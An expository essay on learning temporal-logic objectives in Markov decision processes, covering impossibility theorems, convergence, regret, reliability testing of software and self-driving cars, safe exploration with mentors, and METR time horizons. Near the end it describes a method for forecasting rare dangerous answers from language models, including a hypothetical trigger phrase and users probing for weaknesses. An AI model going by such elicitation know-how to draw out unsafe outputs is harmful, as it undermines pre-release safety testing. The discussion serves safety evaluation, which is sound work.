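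### Formulas whose operators expire

Littman and colleagues changed what LTL formulas mean instead of translating them. In their geometric LTL, each temporal operator has a constant probability θ of expiring at each step. The formula F_θ a is true if a holds at some step before the operator expires, and G_θ a is true if a holds at every step until then. A run's score is the probability, over the random expiry times, that the formula is true. Yang's random deadline is an example of such an expiry time.

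Letting the requirement expire removes the jump in score between impossible failures and very rare ones. Suppose the floor of a room gives way with probability 10⁻⁸ at each step. A robot that stays there forever is certain to fall eventually, so it satisfies "never fall" with probability 0. If the requirement instead expires with probability θ = 0.01 at each step, the robot's score is about 0.999999, compared with 1 for a perfect floor.

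The drawback is the same as for a discount. With θ = 0.01, waiting for the door scores 0.090 on "eventually reach the charger" and jumping scores 0.495, the same values as in the table for γ = 0.99.

Littman and colleagues wanted a language for specifying tasks independently of the environment, which they consider an advantage over reward functions. An owner can use the same formula in another building, but it will still mean "within about 100 steps", which may be plenty of time in a flat and far too little in a warehouse. To choose θ sensibly, she needs some idea of how long the task should take.

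Yang proves that geometric LTL is PAC-learnable. The proof uses the fact that once all operators in a formula expire at the same step, later steps cannot affect whether the formula is true. The probability that this has not happened within H steps is (1 − θ₁θ₂…)^H, where the θs are the operators' probabilities of expiring at each step. If every θ is 0.01, an error of 0.05 requires an H of about 300 for one operator, 30,000 for two and 3 million for three.

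These lengths are sufficient but often much longer than necessary. Consider G_θ F_θ h, which requires that at every step until the outer operator expires, the robot can reach the charger before the inner operator next expires. The outcome is settled once the outer operator has expired and the inner operator has expired at the same step or later. For θ = 0.01, this takes about 200 steps on average, while the two operators take about 10,000 steps to expire at the same step.

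### Episodes and transitions

In 2020, Ruosong Wang, Simon Du, Lin Yang and Sham Kakade proved that if the total reward in an episode is between 0 and 1, the number of episodes a learner needs grows only logarithmically with episode length. Later researchers obtained similar bounds. These results might suggest that a designer could let the episode length go to infinity and keep the guarantee.

The conflict disappears when we count transitions instead of episodes. Suppose a robot in M1 or M2 has to reach the charger within H steps, and let ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. As before, the learner's choice matters only if the best policy succeeds with probability above 0.1. In that case, the robot finds an exit with probability above 0.1 in each episode it spends driving on the landing. If the learner does this for 22 episodes and tosses a coin if it has seen no exit, it fails with probability below ½ ·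 0.9^22, or about 0.049.

| Deadline H | Exit probability above which the choice matters | Episodes | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10⁻³ | 22 | 2,200 |
| 1 million | about 10⁻⁷ | 22 | 22 million |
| 1 billion | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 22 | 22 billion |

The number of episodes stays the same because an episode of length H contains H chances to see a rare exit. This works because the same transition probabilities apply at every step. If they could change between steps, the learner could not use a sample from step 5 to learn about step 500.

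The number of transitions must grow in proportion to H. When the best policy succeeds with probability above 0.2, no policy is within 0.1 of optimal in both M1 and M2, so the argument from the impossibility proof applies. For an exit just frequent enough to reach this probability, the argument shows that a learner needs at least about 10.3 · H transitions. For this pair of buildings, 22H transitions are enough.

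The impossibility theorems are about the number of transitions or steps, so they don't contradict the bounds on the number of episodes. Without a deadline, a single episode would be infinitely long. With a deadline of H steps, a designer who doubles H to get closer to "eventually" still needs only 22 trials of the robot, but each trial takes twice as long.

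## What can be promised without any prior knowledge?

Suppose the owner insists on "eventually reach the charger" and knows nothing about the building. No learner can guarantee her a near-optimal policy by a fixed deadline, but she can still ask for one whose policies approach the best one if it keeps learning forever. Alur and colleagues call this convergence in the limit: in every environment, with probability 1, the probability that the learner's n-th policy satisfies the objective tends to the best achievable value as n grows. Q-learning has this property for discounted reward. For LTL objectives, Alur and colleagues knew of no learner that had it in every environment, although some converged when the best policy succeeds with probability 1. Their impossibility theorem concerns PAC guarantees, so the question of convergence was still open in 2021.

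The answer appears to be yes. A simple learner can use a generative model to sample every state-action pair repeatedly, and after each round compute an optimal policy for the frequencies observed so far. With probability 1, the transition graph it has observed is eventually correct and the frequencies converge to the true probabilities. Chatterjee's bound then implies that, for every ε > 0, the learner's policies are ε-optimal from some round on.

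### What the owner can say at a given moment

Regret measures the performance lost while learning. If the robot chooses a policy for each of K trials, its regret is the sum, over the trials, of the gap between the best satisfaction probability and that of the chosen policy. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than K, so that the average gap tends to zero.

| Promise | What the owner can say while the robot is learning |
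|---|---|
| PAC guarantee | After N samples, this policy is within ε of the best, with a risk of error of at most δ. |
| Sublinear regret with a known bound R(K) | The K policies so far were on average within R(K)/K of the best. |
| Convergence in the limit | Nothing about the current policy, only that the policies will approach the best one eventually. |

A learner with sublinear regret may never stop using bad policies. For example, one that fails completely in trials 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and is optimal in all others, fails 1,000 times in a million trials, an average loss of 0.001. Convergence rules this out, but still allows useless policies for the first billion trials.

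### From temporal logic to average reward

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that a convergent learner exists for every LTL objective. They translate the objective into long-run average reward so they can use existing reward-based algorithms.

The translation needs memory. In an example from Le and colleagues, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once, and it can either wait at home or drive to the station and back. A single trip does not affect the long-run average, so a car that never goes earns the same average as one that goes once, whatever the reward for each move. Knowing the transition probabilities would not help. Le and colleagues therefore use a reward machine to provide this memory.

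Suppose the designer knows the transition graph. She can combine the environment with the formula's automaton and find the end components in which a run can satisfy the objective. Le and colleagues choose a smaller end component with one prescribed action in each state. A robot that follows these actions visits all the component's states again and again with probability 1. The machine gives one point per step as long as the robot follows them, and nothing once it deviates. Rewarding every step in the original end components could fail. For example, if the objective is to keep returning to the charger, and the robot can move freely between charger and landing, these two places form such an end component. A robot that waits on the landing forever would then earn the full average reward and never visit the charger.

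If the machine does not have the graph, it lists the transitions that have occurred in the run and applies the same rule to the graph they form. Each new transition triggers a new calculation and cancels any earlier penalty.

For example, suppose the objective in M1 is never to fall down the stairs. After one failed drive to the left, the machine treats the landing as a place where the robot can stay by driving left, and starts giving it points. When the robot reaches the charger, the machine updates its list and soon gives points for staying there. If the robot had driven right and ended up on the stairs, the machine would have stopped giving points permanently. The points earned on the landing would not matter, because a finite number of points does not change a long-run average.

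The machine can be wrong about an end component only temporarily, because if the robot keeps using the same actions in the same states, every transition those actions allow eventually occurs with probability 1. Le and colleagues conclude that a policy's average reward never exceeds its satisfaction probability, and that the best values of the two are equal. A policy within ε of the best average reward is therefore within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

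This answers another question that Alur and colleagues had left open, whether a reward machine built for the states and actions of one environment can express every LTL objective. It does not conflict with their theorem against robust translations, because that theorem concerns translations into robust objectives, such as discounted reward, and average reward is not robust. The drawback is the size of the machine. A building with three states and two actions has 18 conceivable transitions, which make 262,144 possible lists of transitions. If the designer knows the graph, the machine can be as small as the formula's automaton.

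### A series of discounted problems

Average reward is not PAC-learnable either, so Le and colleagues also had to show that a learner can converge for it. They say earlier convergence proofs covered only restricted classes of environments, such as those where every state can reach every other. The reward machine is not in that class because its list of transitions never gets shorter, so it cannot return to a state with a shorter list.

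Their learner works in rounds. In round k it runs a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with discount factor 1 − 1/k, tolerance 1/k and failure probability 1/k². If a policy's long-run average reward is Δ below the best, its discounted total is about kΔ below the best. This loss grows with k while the tolerance shrinks, so from some round on, only policies with the best average reward are within the tolerance.

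Some rounds will fail because of unlucky samples. The failure probabilities 1/k² add up to about 1.64, so the expected number of failed rounds is at most 1.64. A random count with a finite expectation is finite with probability 1, so the failures eventually stop with probability 1. This is the Borel–Cantelli lemma. If each round instead had an independent 5% risk of failure, failures would continue forever, in about one round in twenty.

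Le and colleagues state the argument for all policies that depend only on the current state, including randomised ones, but it can fail for those. Suppose a robot earns one point per step at the charger and, in round k, leaves it for good with probability 1/k⁴ at each step. Its discounted total is only about 1/k² below the maximum of k, well within the tolerance, but its long-run average is 0. The proof does work for policies that always take the same action in the same state, and planning algorithms can always return one.

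In the building with the slow door and the banister, the discounted learner prefers to jump until about round 1,000 and to wait after that. If the door opened once in a million steps instead of once in a thousand, the learner would switch at about round 1,000,000.

### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram and colleagues wanted an algorithm whose progress depends on properties of the environment rather than on a discount factor. A PAC guarantee is possible if p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability, is known. Their algorithm uses a series of guesses instead. In stage k, it takes 2^(−k) as a lower bound on p_min and aims for a tolerance and a failure probability of 2^(−k) each. The objective is to reach a target, and other LTL objectives reduce to this one.

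Each stage begins with simulated runs from the starting state. At every step, the robot takes an action that looked best in the previous stage or, with a fixed probability μ, a random one. A run ends when the robot reaches the target or seems unable to leave some part of the building. To decide whether the robot is stuck, the learner checks that it has tried each action in that part often enough to have found any exit whose probability is at least 2^(−k).

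The learner then merges end components and uses bounded value iteration to compute a lower and an upper bound on the success probability from each state. It updates the bounds 2^k · |S| times, using the conservative estimates and the update rule from Ashok and colleagues' interval algorithm. It then mostly picks the actions with the highest upper bound.

Here are the first stages for M1, if the learner divides each stage's failure probability equally among the three kinds of error in the proof: inaccurate frequencies, missed transitions and too few samples.

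| Stage k | Assumed p_min | Drives without an exit before the learner treats the landing as closed | Chance of missing an exit with p = 0.1 | Chance of missing an exit with p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 48% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 20 | 12% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 53 | 0.4% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 131 | 0.0001% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 310 | practically 0 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.00098 | about 17,000 | practically 0 | 0.000004% |

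The guess is correct from stage 4 on when p is 0.1, and from stage 10 on when p is 0.001. In earlier stages, the learner may close the landing too soon and compute an upper bound of 0 when the true value is 1. It corrects the mistake once it sees an exit.

### Why only finitely many stages fail

Once 2^(−k) is at most p_min, the policy from stage k is within 2^(−k) of optimal with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k), provided the stage includes enough simulated runs. The learner only outputs policies that always take the same action in the same state. Only finitely many such policies exist, so the best success probability exceeds the next best by a positive gap. When 2^(−k) is smaller than this gap, a policy within 2^(−k) of optimal must be exactly optimal.

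Let K be the first stage at which both conditions hold. The probabilities of failure from stage K onwards add up to at most 2^(1−K), so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many stages fail. The chance of any failure from stage K onwards is also at most 2^(1−K), so an owner who knew that K was 12 could be 99.95% confident that every policy from stage 12 onwards is optimal.

She would have to know both p_min and the gap. In M1, the gap is 1, because driving left always succeeds and driving right always fails, so K depends only on p. If p is one in a billion, K is 30. The paper remarks at one point that K depends only on the gap, but its definition of K also includes p_min, which M1 shows is necessary. In a building with two lifts that reach the charger with probabilities 0.5 and 0.500000001, p_min is almost one half and the guess is correct from stage 2 on, but K is again 30 because the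 gap is one in a billion. Few owners would care about the stages between 2 and 30, since either lift is good enough.

Palasamudram and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gap when all probabilities are fractions:

gap ≥ (2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|)

Here D is the largest common denominator needed for the transition probabilities of any one state and action. For M1 with p = 1/10, D is 10 and the bound is about 4 · 10⁻¹⁸. An owner who relied on the bound would have to wait until stage 58, although the guarantee of exact optimality starts at stage 4.

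All of this is consistent with the impossibility theorems. K is finite in every building, but it has no upper limit across all buildings of a given size. However many samples the learner takes, an exit can be rare enough to appear in none of them, so the learner cannot tell from its data that it has reached stage K.

Le and colleagues state that, with probability 1, every policy is optimal from some round on. Palasamudram and colleagues describe that guarantee as convergence in value only, and call their own stronger. For learners that choose among finitely many policies, convergence in value and eventual optimality are equivalent. Such policies have only finitely many success probabilities, so a sequence of them can approach the best value only by eventually staying at it. The staged algorithm does add an explicit description of K.

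### How many samples a stage needs

The proof requires the learner to see each relevant transition at least

32 · ln(2/δ_P) · r² / (ε_k² · p_k^(2r))

times in stage k. Here ε_k and p_k are both 2^(−k), δ_P is the share of the failure probability allotted to one transition, and r is a number of steps within which the best policy achieves all but ε_k/4 of its success probability. In M1 with p = 0.1, r is 40 for stage 4, and the formula gives about 10^104.

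The learner does not know r, but it can work out a safe value from its guess. If the guess is correct, then once the learner has merged the end components, every run ends within |S| steps with probability at least p_k^|S|. For stage 4, this gives an r of about 51,000 and a sample count that is more than 100,000 digits long.

These numbers depend more on the proof method than on the problem, because the bound assumes that errors can multiply by 1/p_k at every step. Under Chatterjee's bound for environments with the same graph, about 12 million samples of each state and action are enough for stage 4 in a building of this size, and each later stage needs roughly eight times as many as the one before.

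Palasamudram and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical number of simulated runs per stage is unusable. In their experiments, this number grew only with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states found so far. The program also stopped when its bounds no longer improved by much, a rule that carries no guarantee. The experiments therefore tested a related algorithm rather than the one covered by the proof.

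The experiments covered nine models from a standard collection for probabilistic verification, with ten trials per model and a limit of 36 hours. The policies' success rate settled at stage 2 for the median model and at stage 7 for the slowest. It matched the best possible rate to two decimal places on seven models and was 0.01 lower on the other two. The number of samples ranged from 55 to 569 million. On a model of a distributed algorithm with 27,766 states, the learner found its policy after visiting 3.9% of them.

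The policies became good long before the bounds did. On the dining philosophers model, the policy settled at stage 2, but the bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

Most of these models are a weak test of whether a learner chooses well. Chang and Bansal (2026) used the same nine models in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*. On one, the best success probability is about 0.00002, so every policy is near-optimal. On six others, it is 1. Chang and Bansal explain their quick results on these six with a theorem for environments in which every final state the robot can reach is a target. If that condition holds, every policy succeeds with probability 1, because these models have no end components in which a run could avoid the final states forever. That leaves two models on which a poor choice could noticeably lower the success rate.

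### What a regret bound can add

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani published an algorithm for LTL objectives with a regret guarantee in 2025. Palasamudram and colleagues consider such guarantees much weaker than convergence, because they allow an algorithm to produce infinitely many non-optimal policies even if the guarantee never fails.

The example with trials 1, 4, 9 and 16 shows that the criticism is correct. If the values of the policies the robot actually uses converge to the best value, its average loss tends to zero, so its regret is sublinear. But an explicit regret bound gives the owner a guarantee after a finite number of trials, which convergence alone does not.

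A sublinear bound on expected regret has to depend on something the owner does not know. Suppose such a bound R(K) held for every environment of a given size, with trials of some fixed length. The owner could run K trials and keep one of the K policies at random. The expected loss of that policy would be at most R(K)/K, so by Markov's inequality it would be worse than ε-optimal with probability at most R(K)/(Kε). Since R(K)/K tends to zero, she could choose K in advance to make this probability smaller than δ. That would be a PAC guarantee, which is impossible for a non-finitary objective.

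Trials of unlimited length avoid the conflict. In M1 or M2, a robot can drive left until it leaves the landing. If it ends up on the stairs, it can drive right in all later trials. Its regret is at most 1 for every p. But the first trial takes 1/p steps on average, and in M0 it never ends.

### Learning without a model

The learners so far, apart from the algorithms they call on for discounted reward, store estimates of the transition probabilities. Chang and Bansal show that a version of Q-learning converges for reachability without them. It stores one value for each state and action, which is 1 for targets, 0 for other final states and initially 0 everywhere else. When the robot takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the learner updates

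Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a))

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′, and the step size α can be 1/n at the n-th visit to the pair.

Ordinary Q-learning multiplies the value of the next state by a discount factor, and its convergence proof relies on this factor to shrink errors. Chang and Bansal do without it by dividing the error in each state by T, the longest expected time from there to a final state under any policy. Each step uses up one unit of that time, so an exact update multiplies the largest weighted error by at most 1 − 1/T_max, where T_max is the largest T of any state. The random errors from sampling average out as the step sizes shrink, provided the robot keeps trying every action.

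In M1, T_max is 1/p, so the factor is 1 − p. The learner does not need to know this factor, and the values converge for every p above zero, though they may do so very slowly. With step size 1/n, a failed drive to the left leaves the value of driving left unchanged, and a successful one removes 1/n of the remaining error. After n drives, the average error is about n^(−p). For p = 0.1, the estimate is on average about 0.24 too low after a million drives to the left. The policy is correct much sooner. If the robot has already tried both directions, driving left has the higher value from the first arrival at the charger onwards.

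The theorem assumes no end components apart from the final states, which excludes M0. This assumption contains no number, but it is still prior knowledge about the building. If the robot could walk back and forth between two rooms and reach the charger from either with certainty, walking back and forth would also have the value 1, since the robot could always go to the charger later. A policy that picks any action with the highest value might then never go to the charger.

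Merging the end components beforehand solves this, and Chang and Bansal did so for three of the nine models. But merging requires the transition graph, which their learner does not record. They describe handling environments with end components as the most pressing next step. For now, their result does not replace the model-based learners when the owner knows nothing about the building.

The guarantee also concerns only the policy that picks the action with the highest value. With probability 1, this policy is exactly optimal from some time on. The robot itself keeps taking random actions with a fixed probability to learn, so its own success rate may stay below the best forever. A learner's regret can therefore grow in proportion to the number of trials even when its recommendations converge.

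In the experiments, a variant that stores each run and then applies the updates in reverse order did much better than the basic version. On a model whose goal is 76 steps away, the basic version still had an error of 1 after 280 million samples, because each run moves a corrected value back only one state. The variant moves it back to the start in a single pass, and its error was 0 after 215 samples.

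The table below compares this variant with the staged learner on six of the models. The column on settled policies comes from Palasamudram and colleagues, and the two columns on value error come from Chang and Bansal.

| Model | States | Best success probability | Staged learner: samples until the policy settled | Staged learner: samples until the value error stayed below 0.01 | Q-learning in reverse order: samples until the value error stayed below 0.01 |
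|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 7 | 1 | 55 | 28 million | 5 |
| consensus.2 | 272 | 1 | 400,000 | not within 36 hours | 100 |
| firewire | 623 | 1 | 3.4 million | not within 36 hours | 215 |
| rabin.3 | 27,766 | 1 | 450,000 | 930 million | 7 |
| pacman | 498 | 0.55 | 10 million | not within 36 hours | 10,000 |
| csma | 1,038 | 0.5 | 569 million | not within 36 hours | 10 million |

Q-learning's large advantage on value error is partly due to how the error is measured. Chang and Bansal use the midpoint between the staged learner's two bounds as its estimate, so the staged learner has to narrow the whole interval, while Q-learning outputs a single number without bounds. On pacman and csma, where choices may matter, Q-learning also had the benefit of merged end components.

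Q-learning also saves less memory on rabin.3 than it would in the worst case. It stores 45,636 values. A learner that builds a model only has to store the transitions that occur, and there are 137,802 of them, about three times as many. In the worst case, the model would need an entry for every combination of state, action and next state, which for rabin.3 is more than a billion.

The learner still has no reliable way to decide when to stop. In the experiments, Chang and Bansal ended a run once the values were close to the true ones, which they had computed beforehand. The algorithm as printed stops when no value changes by more than a small threshold during a run. In M1, if the first run ends on the stairs, every value is still 0, so the algorithm stops without having learned anything.

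## How much does the worst case matter for real systems?

Chang and Bansal's learner reached nearly correct values within 215 samples on four of the six models in the last table. An owner who sees these results may suspect that the impossibility theorems apply only to unrealistic buildings.

Alur and colleagues partly sympathize with this view. They note that existing algorithms for LTL objectives work well in practice, even in environments with a continuous range of states. They infer that theorists need better measures of difficulty, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. Yang and colleagues likewise state their result for unconstrained environments.

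The impossibility proofs rely on a place where the robot can stay for an extremely long time, with rare exits whose effects depend on what the robot does. If the robot is sure to leave every such place within a few hundred steps, a moderate number of samples is enough to learn how to reach a target. Robots also don't run forever. If its owner will scrap it after ten years, a robot only has to stay off the stairs for ten years. That objective is finitary, so an algorithm with a PAC guarantee exists.

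However, good experimental results only show that hard environments are uncommon among those researchers test. An owner who wants to rely on helpful structure has to know that her building has it, which is the kind of prior knowledge that makes a guarantee possible. A finite lifetime helps even without such knowledge, but how much depends on how long she can test.

### A planned operating time

Suppose the robot will operate for T steps after a test of N steps, and at each step it falls down the stairs with an unknown probability p. It passes the test and then falls during operation with probability

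(1 − p)^N · (1 − (1 − p)^T)

If p is far below 1/T, the robot will probably never fall in its lifetime. If p is far above 1/N, the test will probably reveal the problem. When the test is much shorter than the planned operation, the robot is likely to pass and then fall for a range of p between these extremes. For small p, the probability of this outcome is largest at about p = ln(1 + T/N)/T.

| Length of the test | Most dangerous value of p | Chance of passing the test and then falling |
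|---|---|---|
| T/100 | 4.6/T | 95% |
| T/10 | 2.4/T | 72% |
| T | 0.7/T | 25% |
| 10T | 0.1/T | 3.5% |

These figures hold for any large T and N, so the danger does not depend on p going to zero. For a lifetime of 100 million steps and a test of one million steps, the most dangerous p is about one in 22 million.

Because the number of transitions a learner needs grows in proportion to the deadline, the owner can get her guarantee for ten years of operation only with at least a comparable amount of testing, unless she has prior knowledge. She can finish sooner by testing many robots at once, but if she also plans to operate many robots, T is their combined operating time.

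### Reliability testing

Engineers who certify safety-critical software have the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* whether anyone can show that a program is reliable enough for such uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the discussions behind the 1993 paper began with requirements for a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/N rule, supporting that figure with 95% confidence requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy.

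Littlewood and Strigini considered several sources of evidence besides direct testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the record of faults that engineers have found and repaired. Structural models calculate the reliability of a system from that of its parts. Engineers also argue informally from good practice. They concluded that combining all this evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can validate, but not enough to solve the problem for systems that depend on complex software.

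Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the corresponding calculation for self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about their report, gives the inputs: a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a confidence level of 95%. If each mile counts as an independent sample, the calculation behind the 3/N rule gives the number n of miles that the cars must drive without a death:

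n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 · 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 · 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Paddock, quoted by the engineering site GlobalSpec, said that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Even cars that caused 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the rate in question, would have an 87% chance of driving 1.3 million miles without a death.

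The 275 million miles would only show that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. To estimate a rate of that size to within 20%, a developer would need about 8.8 billion miles of driving, enough to observe about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock find that some demonstrations would take hundreds of billions of miles, and conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Strictly speaking, miles driven before a major software update also no longer count, because a different program drove them.

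### Accelerated tests, simulation and prior evidence

Kalra and Paddock called for new testing methods and adaptive regulation. GlobalSpec lists the options as accelerated tests, simulators, mathematical models, staged scenarios and pilot studies.

An accelerated test makes rare situations frequent and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a child runs in front of a car once in ten million miles, and the car then causes a death with probability 0.05. Such encounters would then cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles. A tester who stages the situation 10,000 times, with dummies or in a simulator, can estimate the 0.05 with a typical error of 0.002. On the road, the same number of encounters would take 100 billion miles.

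But the tester has to get the figure of once in ten million miles from somewhere else, such as records of human driving, and has to think of the situation first. A simulator contains only the transitions its programmers included, so if they left out a rare exit from the landing, a trillion simulated steps will not reveal it. The method works well for dangers that are known and rare, whereas the impossibility proofs rely on exits that the learner has no reason to expect.

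Prior evidence can reduce the testing needed even further, though the conclusion may then depend almost entirely on the prior. After N steps without a fall, the designer who considers all values of p equally likely gives the robot a probability of (N + 1)/(N + T + 1) of surviving another T steps. For a million steps of testing and 100 million of operation, this is about 1%. The designer who began with a probability of one half that falls are impossible gives more than 99.9999% after the same test. To choose between these answers, the owner needs reasons for the prior that do not come from the test.

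A system's design can supply such reasons. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on the assessment of critical systems, describes a complex main channel with a backup so simple that it may have no faults. The system fails only if the main channel fails and the backup has a fault. Suppose tests show that the main channel fails on one demand in 10,000, and the assessor uses a proof or a review of the design to give the backup a 0.1% chance of having a fault. If these two uncertainties are independent, the system fails with probability at most one in ten million. Testing the main channel takes about 30,000 demands, while testing the whole system to this level would take 30 million.

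These methods have not closed the gap for complex software without such a design. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, judged that very high dependability still could not be soundly demonstrated before the software went into operation. Pilot studies collect the missing evidence during operation. According to the table above, if each stage adds a tenth to the experience so far, the probability that the first failure falls in any given stage is at most 3.5%, whatever p is, but these risks add up over many stages. A manufacturer may be able to learn from a first failure and carry on, unless that failure is catastrophic.

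### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The impossibility theorems hold even when the learner can recover from any mistake it makes while learning. Yang and colleagues let it sample any state and action, and Alur and colleagues let it return to the start, so a mistake uses up only one sample. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful.

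Without resets, the robot can fail in M1 and M2 even if exits are common. A learner with only one continuing run chooses each action from the history so far, so it is a policy. As shown earlier, every policy's probabilities of reaching the charger in M1 and M2 add up to 1, so the robot reaches the charger with probability at most one half in at least one of the buildings. This is true even if p is one half, when four samples with resets would be enough to find the right direction with 95% confidence. The first exit in a single run also reveals the right direction, but by then the robot may be at the foot of the stairs.

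Knowing p_min does not help here, since this argument does not depend on p being small, but an owner who knows the transition graph can work out the right direction before the robot moves. The convergence results have the same limitation, because they concern the policies a learner recommends after sampling freely, not whether a robot survives while it learns.

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved a more general result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). Under an assumption about the true environment, a learner whose performance is guaranteed to approach the optimum in every computable environment is destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. It can't permanently ignore any behaviour that might turn out to be better, so it keeps exploring and eventually tries something fatal.

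An alternative agent called Mentee explores by handing control to a mentor, with a probability that depends on how much the agent expects to learn. It has a more modest guarantee, that its performance will approach the mentor's.

In a finite building, a simple remedy is for the robot to ask a mentor what to do the first time it enters each place, and remember the answer. If the mentor always recommends the same action in the same place, the robot asks at most |S| questions and then does exactly as well as the mentor. The size of p doesn't matter, because the robot never has to discover the rare exits itself.

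This fails when there are infinitely many states, because the robot may never see the same one twice. It then has to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* assumes the learner can do this. It treats each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. In general, the learner must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that could be learned when mistakes are harmless, both the share of rounds in which the learner asks and its loss relative to the mentor can go to zero.

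*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to MDPs with irreversible dynamics, infinitely many states and no resets. It keeps the transfer between similar states and adds standard assumptions from online learning. Under these conditions, both the learner's regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the time horizon T.

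A sublinear bound on regret is a strong requirement when falls are permanent. Suppose that in a run of T steps, an agent that falls loses one point per step for the rest of the run, and the comparison policy never falls. An agent with a 1% chance of falling in the first half then loses at least T/200 points on average. This loss grows linearly with T, so to meet the bound, the probability of an early fall must go to zero as T grows. We can't tell from sublinear growth alone how large T must be before the risk is acceptable.

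The mentor supplies knowledge the robot would otherwise need in advance. If the mentor has never encountered a particular rare exit either, both may walk into it.

### Rare behaviours of language models

A large language model answers queries by drawing text at random from probabilities it computes. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it gives dangerous answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that these tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. A dangerous answer too rare to appear in testing may therefore occur after release.

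Their method relies on the developer being able to measure more than whether an answer was dangerous. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a randomly drawn answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The developer can often compute the probability of a specific answer directly from the model, even if it is one in a billion. The robot's owner cannot do this because she sees only samples, not the probabilities they came from.

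For each query with elicitation probability p, Jones and colleagues compute a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to queries too rare for the test to contain. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, setting S to 1/n gives

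−ln Q(n) = (e^b · n)^(1/a)

Since a is negative, −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n. (One line of the paper's derivation has the wrong sign for b.)

Suppose the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities above 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 10⁻⁴. Then a tenfold increase in n reduces −ln Q by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase reduces it by a third again. The forecast elicitation probability is then about 0.2% for the top query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top query in 100,000.

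Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Across four models, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

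The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The successful forecasts also extrapolate over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand test queries to a billion queries in use requires extrapolating over six.

The assumption of a straight line takes the place of the missing data. Extreme value theory offers some support for it. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest values in large samples approaches one of three types, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail of this form. But no theorem guarantees that a particular model follows it, or that a test of 1,000 queries is large enough to show the tail.

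Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the behaviour, while similar phrases have no effect. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of not including the phrase, and its ten highest scores would then show no sign of the problem. The phrase has an 83% chance of appearing at least once in 90,000 queries. The method also assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, which may not be true if people deliberately look for weaknesses.

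### Measuring agents on long tasks

Language-model agents carry out tasks over many steps, for instance by writing and running code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a 50% time horizon to measure how difficult a task an agent can complete. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. This empirical measure is unrelated to the deadline H of a finitary objective, and the impossibility theorems imply nothing about its value.

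METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's success on tasks of different lengths. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that this requires some tasks the agent cannot solve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR's estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

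The task lengths are also uncertain. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this could lower the 50% horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%.

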